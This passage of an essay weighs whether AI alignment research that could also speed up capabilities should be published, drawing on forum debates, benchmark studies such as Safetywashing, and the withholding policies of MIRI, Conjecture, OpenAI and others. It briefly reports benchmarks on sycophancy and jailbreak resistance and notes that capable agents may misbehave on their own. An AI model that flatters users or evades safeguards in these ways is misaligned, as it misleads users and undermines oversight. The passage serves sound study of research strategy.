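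But decision theory could also help someone build a paperclip maximiser, which has to make decisions too. Dai suggested that people interested in friendly AI work only on single-use topics. Metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean) and metaphilosophy (the study of how anyone could settle a philosophical question) seemed single-use to him, because only someone trying to build a friendly AI needs them. Logical uncertainty seemed dual-use, and so did decision theory, though less clearly. In the discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, he said he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. He admitted that spending more on the single-use topics would not speed them up much.

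He thought AIXI would fail because its decision theory was wrong, and the people trying to make it practical didn't seem to have noticed. Publishing the correction might remove an obstacle that was protecting everybody. People on LessWrong made up a large share of those working on decision theory for AI, so their silence might matter even though they were few.

Nesov did not think anyone could separate decision theory from the theory of friendly AI. To build human preferences into an AI, a researcher has to know what it means for an agent to believe or decide something, and where in the agent to look for what it prefers. Work on decision theory had clarified all of this for him. He wrote that if everyone stopped this work, "we lose automatically".

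Dai had noticed the same connections but found them alarming. Someone who starts with Coherent Extrapolated Volition has to ask what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to logical uncertainty. People who start on a safe topic therefore tend to drift towards a dangerous one, and as they publish, they attract newcomers who may be less careful. Dai himself had trouble stopping, and he later agreed to attend a MIRI workshop because he was curious where the others would take decision theory. He proposed the rule and still struggled to follow it, so a whole field probably wouldn't manage to.

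Whether a topic counts as hazardous theory or safety research also depends on what the careful builder wants to build. In *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field*, Dai later criticised the plan of racing to build a friendly AI first. Someone replied that the current idea was an AI for one limited job, such as enforcing a ban on other AI. That AI would presumably need decision theory but not metaethics, so its builders would depend on the topic Dai had given up and have little use for the ones he considered safe.

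### Risk per year and risk over all time

Nesov accepted that open work on friendly AI might make a catastrophe more likely within any given number of years. But he thought it would lower the risk that nobody ever builds a friendly AI, from very roughly 97% to 95%. A friendly AI would end the danger for good, whereas a catastrophe avoided one year could still happen the next.

Dai wanted to wait for a better opportunity, which he hoped would come from whole brain emulation (a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer) or some other way to make researchers more intelligent. Emulated researchers could run fast enough to do thousands of years of thinking in a much shorter time. But if open work made unfriendly AI arrive sooner, humanity might not survive long enough to get that opportunity.

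The table gives an invented example whose fourth row matches Nesov's two estimates. In the last two rows, if neither a friendly nor an unfriendly AI has arrived within 20 years, emulation arrives and gives a fixed chance of success.

| | No open work | Open work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe each year | 2% | 3% |
| Chance of friendly AI each year | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| Catastrophe within 20 years | 33% | 45% |
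| Friendly AI ever, without emulation | 3% | 5% |
| Friendly AI ever, if emulation offers a 5% chance | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| Friendly AI ever, if emulation offers a 30% chance | 20.8% | 18.2% |

The fourth row is the yearly chance of friendly AI divided by the yearly chance of either event. The last two rows depend on the chance of reaching year 20 with neither event having happened, which is 66% without open work and 53% with it. Open work is better only if emulation offers less than about an 11% chance of success.

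Nesov therefore had to assume that emulation would not help much. He argued that careless groups would get emulated researchers too, so friendly AI would still lose the race unless its supporters controlled most of the emulations. Dai expected a fairer race, which friendly AI might win by a small margin. He added that a group in control of emulation would have no strong reason to hurry. Nesov answered, "No strong reason but natural stupidity," but agreed that it made sense to sacrifice the earlier chance if the later one was much better. By the end they disagreed mostly about emulation, which did not exist yet, and little about whether decision theory was dual-use.

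Another participant objected that nobody should accept a fairly predictable short-term loss for an unpredictable long-term gain. In the example, open work adds 12 percentage points of risk within 20 years in return for a gain of two points spread over all future time, and both numbers are guesses.

Nesov proposed working openly at first and privately later. He thought the existing theory was too weak to be dangerous, and that a closed project would never get started without an open one to recruit from. Dai replied that if people drift from safe topics to unsafe ones, the open work has to stop well before the closed project begins. Neither could say how to recognise the right moment.

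### Differential progress as a test

Almost everyone in these disputes accepts differential progress, the policy of speeding up protective knowledge relative to dangerous knowledge, as the right test for a result. It is easy to misapply. Suppose that friendly AI arrives at a rate of s a year and unfriendly AI at a rate of u, so the chance that friendly AI comes first is

s / (s + u)

A result improves this chance if it raises s by a larger percentage than it raises u. With s at 1% and u at 10%, the chance is 9.1%. A result that raises s by 20%, to 1.2%, and u by 10%, to 11%, increases the chance to 9.8%, even though it adds five times as many percentage points to u as to s.

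The percentage rule doesn't account for better opportunities that may come later. In the table, open work more than doubles the yearly chance of friendly AI and raises the yearly chance of catastrophe by only half, so it easily passes the rule. But it does worse in the last row because fewer futures survive long enough to reach emulation.

The rule also treats s and u as independent, but they may not be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, systems at each level of capability are in use for half as long before better ones replace them. Safety researchers then have half as long to work with each generation. A result that speeds up capability therefore reduces safety progress to some extent, and its author should subtract that loss from any direct help the result gives to safety.

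Going slower also prolongs exposure to danger. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), part of the danger accrues every month that a capable system is in use, while safety research builds knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level. At full speed, a lab gives 5% of its computing power to safety and gets through the critical period in 18 months. If it took 36 months with the same share, it would do twice as much safety research but spend twice as long exposed to the monthly danger. The slower pace reduces that part of the danger only if the additional knowledge cuts the average monthly risk by more than half.

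All of this assumes that someone can estimate how a result will affect s and u. When a result is new, even the researchers who produced it may be unable to do so, as the Berkeley physicists showed with their step towards plutonium.

### Looking inside neural networks

Machine learning brought a new version of the dispute, this time over interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. *Mechanistic* interpretability tries to recover the steps of the network's calculation. A developer who could do this well might be able to catch a model deceiving people, but might also see how to make the model more capable.

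In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote that they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. But two papers on improving models were motivated mainly by Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. Both research teams confirmed this. Good interpretability tools could also shorten the trial-and-error cycle for anyone training models.

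Hobbhahn and Chan were not reassured by the short record, because they thought a tool's usefulness for capability would probably grow in proportion to its usefulness for safety. If so, interpretability had been harmless only because it was not yet useful for either. One commenter imagined a tool good enough to show how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, chooses its moves, so that a programmer could code the same method by hand without the network. The commenter thought alignment required this level of understanding and expected it to make AI much more capable too. "I think it's all one tech tree," the commenter wrote, comparing it to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors.

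If that is right, premise 4 fails just when it matters, because the results that safety needs most are also the most hazardous. The strongest reply was that far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capability, so the same help would be a much larger share of interpretability's progress. Another reply was that thousands of people try to make models more capable and mostly fail, so someone who isn't trying will rarely succeed by accident. Stephen Casper, a researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, added that many techniques for making a network more interpretable also make it perform worse.

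The participants had little evidence to settle this. Two of them discussed a bet on whether good machine-learning engineers would list anything by Chris Olah, Anthropic's best-known interpretability researcher, among the ten most useful things to read for getting better at their job. One wanted two-to-one odds to bet that they would, and the other thought the chances were about four to one against.

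*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post from Stanford, gives a stronger example of interpretability research improving capabilities. Researchers have closely studied attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences a language model's output. Their work on oddities such as attention sinks, positions that receive a lot of attention whatever they contain, led to many fundamental improvements. Much of this work was informal analysis by people who wanted better models. The example therefore supports the idea that understanding a network helps to improve it, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of studying one for safety.

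In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares took a position close to Nesov's. He supported interpretability research and guessed that it was not yet close to improving models much. But he expected it to produce serious gains in capability before it was good enough to save anyone, and he wanted researchers to stop publishing by then. They could still share results within a network of people committed to not using them to advance capability. He stressed that open work aimed directly at capability was a much bigger problem.

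One reader thought this plan underestimated the harm secrecy would do, because it treated interpretability as a search for a single insight. Much of interpretability is software, which improves when thousands of people use it and report problems. The reader would rather have AI capability arrive six months early with good tools available to everyone than six months late without them. This suggests treating a theory and a tool differently, even when both come from the same project.

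### The case for publishing nothing

In 2024 Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, urged people to stop publishing AI ideas altogether and share them only privately with alignment researchers they trust. Leake thought research very rarely helps alignment alone, because almost any design for an aligned AI is a few changes away from an unaligned one. Alignment also takes longer, since more of its steps have to be done in sequence, and many more people work on capability. Leake told readers to ask whether a result helps alignment *more than* capability. If it didn't, it made no difference how small the harm was or how much of the idea was already public. Leake advised people to keep their results to themselves for the time being, because there was no good system for sharing them privately.

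When a reader asked which alignment research had been good to publish, Leake named work on what goal to give an AI, as opposed to how to make the AI adopt it, and included decision theory as an example. Dai had given up decision theory because it seemed to help both sides. If two people this worried about the same danger classify the same topic differently, the distinction between hazardous theory and safety research isn't much use as a rule for a whole field.

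A commenter quantified the argument from numbers. If ten times as many people work on capability as on safety, and the two groups are about equally good, then moving every safety researcher to capability would speed up capability research by only about 10%. With s at 1% and u at 10%, as before, suppose that silence halves the speed of safety research but prevents a capability speedup of that size. Then s falls to 0.5% and u to about 9.1%, and the chance that friendly AI comes first drops from 9.1% to 5.2%.

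The calculation assumes that safety research is no more useful to capability than capability research is. Leake's supporters cited reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a counterexample. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on it, and it helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a product that millions of people wanted. The commenter doubted that RLHF had made that much difference. Another participant pointed out that such a technique can hasten AGI without a technical breakthrough, because profitable products attract investment.

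The most useful criticism of Leake came from people who knew how capability research works. They said that ideas are plentiful and most are wrong, so researchers ignore them unless someone provides experimental evidence. Sharing an idea alone therefore gives away little. To make it hazardous, someone would have to train models to show that it works, and a safety researcher could hardly do that without noticing. This argument is less reassuring when a theory is so compact that readers could easily test it themselves.

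### Measuring the side effects

Measurement could replace some of this guesswork. It might also help automated safety research keep up, since the lack of a good score holds that research back, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also notes.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether benchmarks that claim to measure safety really measure something else. They took 12 standard tests of ability, such as mathematics problems and common-sense questions, and rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread. A model's capability score is

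w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is its rescaled score on one test. The weights w, whose squares add up to 1, are the ones that make the models' totals differ as much as possible. For 26 chat models, this single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation across all 12 tests.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation,

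ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With five models and only the top two in swapped positions, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 90%. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, two tests of ability had a correlation of 67.5% on average. The table shows some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

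| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Long reading passages, used in research on supervising AI (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Discrimination in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written tricks to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
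| Not repeating the user's opinions back (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

*Safetywashing* found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it studied rose with general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which is what the title means. Scores on some other benchmarks fell, which matters just as much, because more capable models were more inclined to flatter users and knew more about weapons.

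Small choices of method can decide the result. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is always 95% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it scores 0.0925 because it is right more often. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

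For most of the areas of safety research they studied, Ren and colleagues also listed plausible verbal arguments for and against working on them, and found such arguments a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capability. This is a problem for anyone who sorts topics into single-use and dual-use by argument, as Dai and Leake did. But the correlations do not show that they sorted the topics wrongly. A high correlation for ethics means that more capable models know more about ethics. For publication, it matters only whether research on ethics makes models more capable, and the correlation does not measure that.

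Later work gives mixed evidence on how closely safety and capability are linked. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) still cites the strong correlation as a reason to ask what safety benchmarks measure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds capability and safety only partly linked, and reports that training aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. This supports premise 4, because it means some safety work has effects separate from capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes early evidence that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains that a stronger model can look worse partly because it can help with harmful tasks that were beyond weaker models,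 as when GPT-5 could help design a weapon but GPT-2 was not capable enough.

These correlations are fragile. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined a test in which models read records of what AI agents did and pick out the unsafe ones. Across 20 models, overall accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a standard knowledge test, but the share of safe records a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 across the first nine models. Even if two measures were unrelated, testing nine models would typically produce a correlation of around 0.35, positive or negative, by chance. Testing 26 models, the number Ren and colleagues used, would produce about 0.2. Benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) were often unsure whether anyone used their safety benchmarks as intended, and some questioned whether such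 benchmarks meant much.

A researcher with a single new technique can test it more directly by applying it to one model and measuring how much the model's safety and capability each change. This catches a safety method that mainly makes the model more capable, but it misses whatever other people later build on the result. The induction-heads work would have passed easily, since describing a model doesn't change its scores, yet it inspired two papers on improving models.

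### Judging a particular result

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, suggested the most practical question, which is whether a result would directly help someone working on capability without also helping anyone understand models. A faster training method clearly would if the researcher had tested it on real models, and even the critics of Leake's proposal thought that researcher should reconsider publishing. Nanda also thought that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else.

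The risk of publishing a result also depends on how fundamental it is. Hobbhahn and Chan saw the most danger in basic insights into how networks work, because these can change how people design and train them. Methods that only detect something inside a model seemed less risky to them, and another example of a known kind of mechanism seemed hardly risky. They advised releasing the more dangerous results in stages, first to a few trusted colleagues, then perhaps on a specialist forum, and only later to the whole field. An author who is unsure should ask someone more experienced.

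A researcher's good track record is weak evidence that their work is safe, because a few results account for most of the good and most of the harm. If one result in 20 were seriously hazardous, there would still be a 77% chance that none of a researcher's first five results was.

By these criteria, a finished enabling theory is easy to judge because it is fundamental, it works, and a careless builder could use it at once. The earlier results that lead to it are much harder to judge, and many may already be public by the time somebody recognises the theory. The most advanced safety research is also hard to judge. Someone in the 2023 discussion asked about a tool that could explain every mechanism in a network in easily understood terms. The person who answered wasn't sure whether to publish it. They pointed out that the main reason to publish interpretability research is to help the field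 progress, and that this reason would hardly apply once the field had reached its goal.

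## Research groups that have withheld results

Several AI groups have had to decide whether to withhold their own results, and a few wrote down rules for doing so. Their records show how withholding works day to day, but outsiders can learn little from them about whether it did any good.

### MIRI's move to nondisclosure

The Singularity Institute seems to have had no written rule about withholding results in its early years. In the comments on lukeprog's *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), one person recalled Carl Shulman writing that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building AGI, and expected that outsiders would never see much of it. Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog), the executive director, doubted that most of the work was too dangerous to release. He was trying to write a public list of open problems in friendly AI, and said he talked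 almost non-stop inside the institute about the need to publish.

The institute, by then called MIRI, published its theory of logical induction after checking whether it was dangerous. Anna Salamon, a member of its board by 2018, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure it wasn't. Logical induction is a way of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted, so it belongs to the topic that Wei Dai had classed as dual-use. Salamon described logical induction as a moderate amount of mathematics with no practical engineering.

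In November 2018 MIRI stopped publishing results by default. Most would now stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous research, in a field where people routinely post papers online before peer review.

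The main work MIRI began withholding was a research programme it had started in 2017. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers in a network to reduce its errors. It works on almost anything, but the resulting network is very hard to understand. MIRI wanted an equally general method whose workings people could follow. Its researchers built experimental software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and released no technical details. They did not expect the method to classify pictures of cats any time soon, and guessed that most outsiders would find the work academic.

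A broadly applicable replacement for gradient descent could well have become an enabling theory, or part of one. MIRI didn't think anyone could tell beforehand whether a theory of alignment would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number, so if a quantity lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The method guarantees that errors can't exceed the stated limits, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. MIRI would want everyone to have a theory of alignment like that. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and a theory of alignment that resembled it might start new lines of capability research. Finding out where an insight led might take five or ten years.

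MIRI's policy was to withhold nearly everything until researchers could separate hazardous theory from safety research, so it did not rely on premise 4. MIRI accepted that the reason for withholding would be weaker if existing methods were already on the brink of AGI. New foundations would then arrive too late to affect capability much, and alignment research would be valuable mostly for direct use on existing systems. But its staff disagreed about how near AGI was, and its leadership did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close.

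Another reason for the policy was that some researchers, including the executive director, Nate Soares, had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences for capability they had not yet worked out. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let researchers discuss an idea with colleagues before checking whether it was safe, as long as the check came before MIRI made the idea public. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own reports, with no comparison group. But a reader of Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) described the same inhibition in biosecurity, where people avoid discussing in public how to prevent the attacks they worry about.

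Much of the rest of MIRI's case for withholding results had nothing to do with danger. Writing for outsiders takes time, and MIRI thought its half-formed ideas were of little use to them. It compared these ideas to the laboratory notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into a few equations. A group with no dangerous results could have adopted the policy for these reasons, so danger alone doesn't explain MIRI's silence. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain it either, because MIRI sold nothing.

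The policy also let MIRI share a finding with another closed safety group, or with a project that had shown a strong commitment to the common good, while withholding it from everyone else. MIRI acknowledged that waiting to publish a result would give others less time to build on it and make it more likely that someone else would find it independently. One graduate student planning a dissertation on related problems worried that he might spend years rediscovering insights MIRI already had.

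### How the closed research ended

By December 2019 MIRI felt that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that progress looked too slow given how soon they thought AGI might come. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments.

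This outcome is poor evidence either that secrecy was a mistake or that it works. Most ambitious research fails, and this project might have failed just as thoroughly in public. No leak came to light, but a programme that produced nothing its leaders wanted to build on may have had nothing worth leaking. If it never contained a hazardous theory, MIRI suffered all the disadvantages of secrecy without preventing any harm, although nobody could have known that in 2018.

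The failure also stayed partly secret. Soares described the aim in a sentence and did not explain the technical failure, so another group could not use the announcement to avoid the same mistakes. MIRI reported that many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. That was at least some reason to withhold a negative result, which researchers in an ordinary field would have little reason to do. People who had worked with Soares on alignment later said they should have shared more.

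MIRI withheld research by default but still published some of it. In 2020 its researchers published Cartesian frames, a framework for describing agents without first fixing where the agent ends and its environment begins, and infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis a reasoner has considered. But MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so outsiders could not judge the unpublished work from what was published.

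By 2024, MIRI prioritized policy and public communication over research. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough, and it wanted governments to agree to halt work on smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted them to build the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project. Such an agreement seemed less hopeless than before because the public had taken an interest in the danger after ChatGPT's release.

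Another of its reasons for the change was that OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected. This made it seem more plausible to them that AGI needed few or no further algorithmic advances. If that is right, a responsible discoverer may have no missing theory to withhold.

### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, wrote a much more detailed procedure, its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). The policy applies only to information that could speed up the development of AGI, not to information that would merely embarrass the company. Its examples include code that trains neural networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a specific theory that leads to such a technique. Less obviously, they include the fact that Conjecture was using, or was even interested in, a technique that was already public,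 which is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

Every project had one of three levels:

- Secret: only people on a written list could know about it.
- Private: looser groups could know, such as the whole company or part of the alignment community.
- Public: anyone could know.

Each secret or private project had an access document that recorded who knew what. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, acted as coordinator and had access to everything. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably lead to progress in capability was supposed to start out secret. To add someone to a project, a member first spoke to the project's leader and then gave the other members a chance to object. Leahy settled any objection, and he could veto an addition even when the team was unanimous.

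Conjecture required more agreement at each step towards making information public. A secret project became private only if every member and the coordinator agreed. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and the approval of a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Requiring outside approval is unusual, since MIRI made such decisions internally. Conjecture discouraged attempts to make public information private again, because people keep copies and a withdrawal attracts attention.

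Conjecture kept its access lists short because a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Its requirement that members agree unanimously to release a project is also harder to meet in a larger group. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, three members will all agree 73% of the time, but twelve will all agree only 28% of the time. A larger project is therefore more likely to leak and less likely to be released by agreement.

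Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* made the rules public at the end of July 2022, and readers found other weak points. One worried that a busy coordinator would delay every project that needed his approval. Critics of the company later noted that the policy bound Conjecture only as long as its leaders wanted it to. Leahy had helped found EleutherAI, a group devoted to open research, but within a few years he had adopted one of the strictest policies in the field, and he might change his approach again.

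Little public evidence exists about the policy's results, and there seems to be no public record of how many projects Conjecture kept secret, how many it later released, or whether any leaked. One reader of the company's eight-month retrospective, Leahy, Black and colleagues' *Conjecture* (2022), called the policy thoughtful and credited the company with distinguishing work it was happy to have released from actual progress on alignment. Leahy, like MIRI, later moved from withholding research to public advocacy. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the danger of extinction from superintelligent AI.

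### GPT-2 in stages

When MIRI made its research private by default in 2018, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. Less than three months after MIRI's announcement, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing concerns about misuse.

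On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI published a paper on the method but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam, abuse and phishing. Over almost nine months, it then released versions with more and more parameters, the values that training adjusts.

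| Date in 2019 | Largest version open to everyone |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

OpenAI alone decided when to take each step. It gave several research groups early access to larger versions so they could study possible misuse. One of them, at the Middlebury Institute in California, showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. When it released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

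By then other people had built their own versions. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released a model of the same size. They had followed OpenAI's paper, collected similar web pages and used about $50,000 worth of computing. The original had been exclusive for about six months. Leahy, then a student in Munich, had also tried to reproduce GPT-2 and planned to release the result, but he changed his mind in the summer of 2019 after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. His version turned out to be much weaker than the original. He thought GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, but he wanted to support the custom of laboratories taking time over a release because a later model might be dangerous.

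Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and the lack of visible misuse that autumn seemed to support them. But it has more than one possible explanation. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, the delay may have given people time to prepare, or the misuse may have gone unnoticed. The full release was the best test because it removed any protection the delay had provided. No wave of machine-written propaganda followed, so the fears about this model were probably too strong.

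Staged release had a clear advantage over MIRI's policy because OpenAI could watch what people did with each version before releasing the next, whereas MIRI learned nothing about the effects of work it withheld. That advantage depends on hazards growing gradually and people surviving them. If the first really dangerous attempt is fatal, as *AGI Ruin* claims, the earlier stages may look safe.

GPT-2 also shows how withholding a model differs from withholding a theory. OpenAI published the theory on the first day and temporarily withheld only the finished model, which others could rebuild with a modest budget and some patience. If somebody published an enabling theory and withheld only the resulting AGI, the small groups in premise 2 would have everything they needed to build their own.

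### The frontier laboratories since 2023

The large companies have since moved towards the opposite arrangement, in which customers can use a model but nobody outside learns how the company made it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about a hundred pages long but omitted both, along with the architecture, hardware and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important later.

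Google has also withheld details of its language models. In 2022 it disclosed that PaLM had 540 billion parameters, but a year later it withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2. The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff in early 2023 that the company would share papers only after it had turned the work into products.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and authors had to persuade several staff members that publication was worthwhile. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the 2017 transformer paper, which introduced the design behind modern language models. The newspaper also reported that the company had stopped a paper that would have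 made its Gemini model look worse than a rival. Some of these researchers may have had their own papers blocked under the new rules, which could have biased their accounts. DeepMind's researchers still publish a good deal, including a long discussion of routes to superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues.

Anthropic gives a reason closer to MIRI's. In a March 2023 statement of its views, it said that it generally does not publish capability research because it does not want to speed up progress. It also said that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic gave up most of a year's sales by waiting, which makes the safety explanation more believable. But a company with competitors would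 also want to keep its capability research unpublished.

Even a sincere policy of withholding results protects little if others publish. DeepSeek and Meta have described the training of their models in detail, down to the number of processor-hours. Withholding a method that competitors have already published protects a company's own plans more than it protects the public.

### Commercial secrecy or caution

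Secrecy alone can't show whether a laboratory withholds its methods mainly for safety or mainly for profit, because either motive can produce it. Suppose, hypothetically, that an outsider thinks the two motives equally likely, and that a laboratory with either motive would keep its methods secret 90% of the time. Finding that the methods are secret then leaves the odds at one to one. Now suppose the laboratory gives a hazardous result to a rival's safety team, which a cautious laboratory would do 30% of the time and a profit-seeking one 3% of the time. The odds become ten to one in favour of caution, a probability of about 91%. If the laboratory instead suppresses a paper because the result makes a competitor look good, which a cautious laboratory would do 5% of the time and a profit-seeking one 40% of the time, the odds become eight to one against caution, and its probability is about 11%.

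The length of a delay also helps show why a group is withholding a result. A group that withholds a theory until a safe design exists should tie its release to progress on safety, however long that takes. Six months is a long time in the language model market but a short time in alignment research. If a safe design has about a 5% chance of arriving each year, as in the earlier model, it has about a 2.5% chance of arriving during a six-month embargo. DeepMind's reported rule therefore fits commercial secrecy much better than waiting for a safe design.

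A laboratory's records would also be useful evidence if they showed that reviewers wrote down the expected harm of a result before they knew how much it was worth, that they blocked results with no commercial value, and that someone outside the company checked their decisions. Conjecture's access documents and outside votes would have provided some of this evidence if the company had published them. Such records could themselves reveal which subjects are promising, so an auditor bound to secrecy might have to read them on the public's behalf.

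Most laboratories are probably motivated by both caution and profit, which often lead to the same decision. The two are easier to tell apart when they conflict. Either could lead a laboratory to hide a better training method, but only caution would lead it to keep a popular model off the market, and only profit would lead it to sell access to a powerful model while concealing its weaknesses.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs might contain errors. Mathematicians can use and criticise the manuscripts, but they can't query the model or learn how OpenAI trained it.

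This arrangement is cautious about ordinary misuse, because a spammer or a careless builder can't run a proof about geometry. It does much less to keep an underlying method secret. Every competitor can see from the 722 manuscripts that some way of training a model produces mathematics like this, and knowing that alone makes the method easier to find.

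## What secrecy does to research and to trust

Because OpenAI keeps its training method secret, nobody outside the company can point out a mistake in it. The first half of premise 5 is that the benefits of secrecy outweigh harms like this one. Much of the harm is to safety research, so a group that withholds a theory until a safe design exists may also delay that design.

### How secrecy slows research

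Suppose an argument for a design's safety contains a subtle mistake, and each competent reader has a 5% chance of noticing it. Five colleagues will find it 23% of the time, and 50 readers 92% of the time. The colleagues' real chance is probably lower, because people who work together tend to share assumptions.

Capability researchers can soon tell from experiments whether a method works, but safety researchers have no test as good. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom suspects that developers therefore fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, and that outsiders help safety research more than capability research.

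Groups that work in secret also repeat each other's failures. Suppose that ten approaches to a problem look equally promising, only one works, and a group needs a year to test each one. Five groups that share their results can divide up the list and will find the answer in 1.5 years on average. If each group instead works through the list in its own random order and tells nobody the results, the first success takes 2.2 years on average, so duplication alone cuts the speed of research by about a third.

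Donors and job applicants can't tell whether a secret group is any good. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, compared this to what economists call a market for lemons, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about. Suppose half of all secret groups do work worth $2 million a year to a donor and the other half do worthless work. A donor who can't tell them apart will offer at most $1 million a year. If a good group costs $1.2 million a year to run, because its researchers have attractive offers elsewhere, it closes. The worthless groups cost less, so they carry on until the donors notice.

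A group with a public record from earlier years can escape this for a while, as MIRI did. Secrecy also makes recruitment harder, because the most capable young researchers have the most to gain from publishing work that shows their ability. Bostrom gives this as a reason for companies to be open even if they care only about profit. This disadvantage for secret safety groups has probably shrunk now that the largest companies also publish less.

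### Taylor's account of MIRI

A group that withholds a theory because it is dangerous can't show outsiders the danger without revealing the theory. Taylor's experience suggests that colleagues inside the group may not be able to check the danger either.

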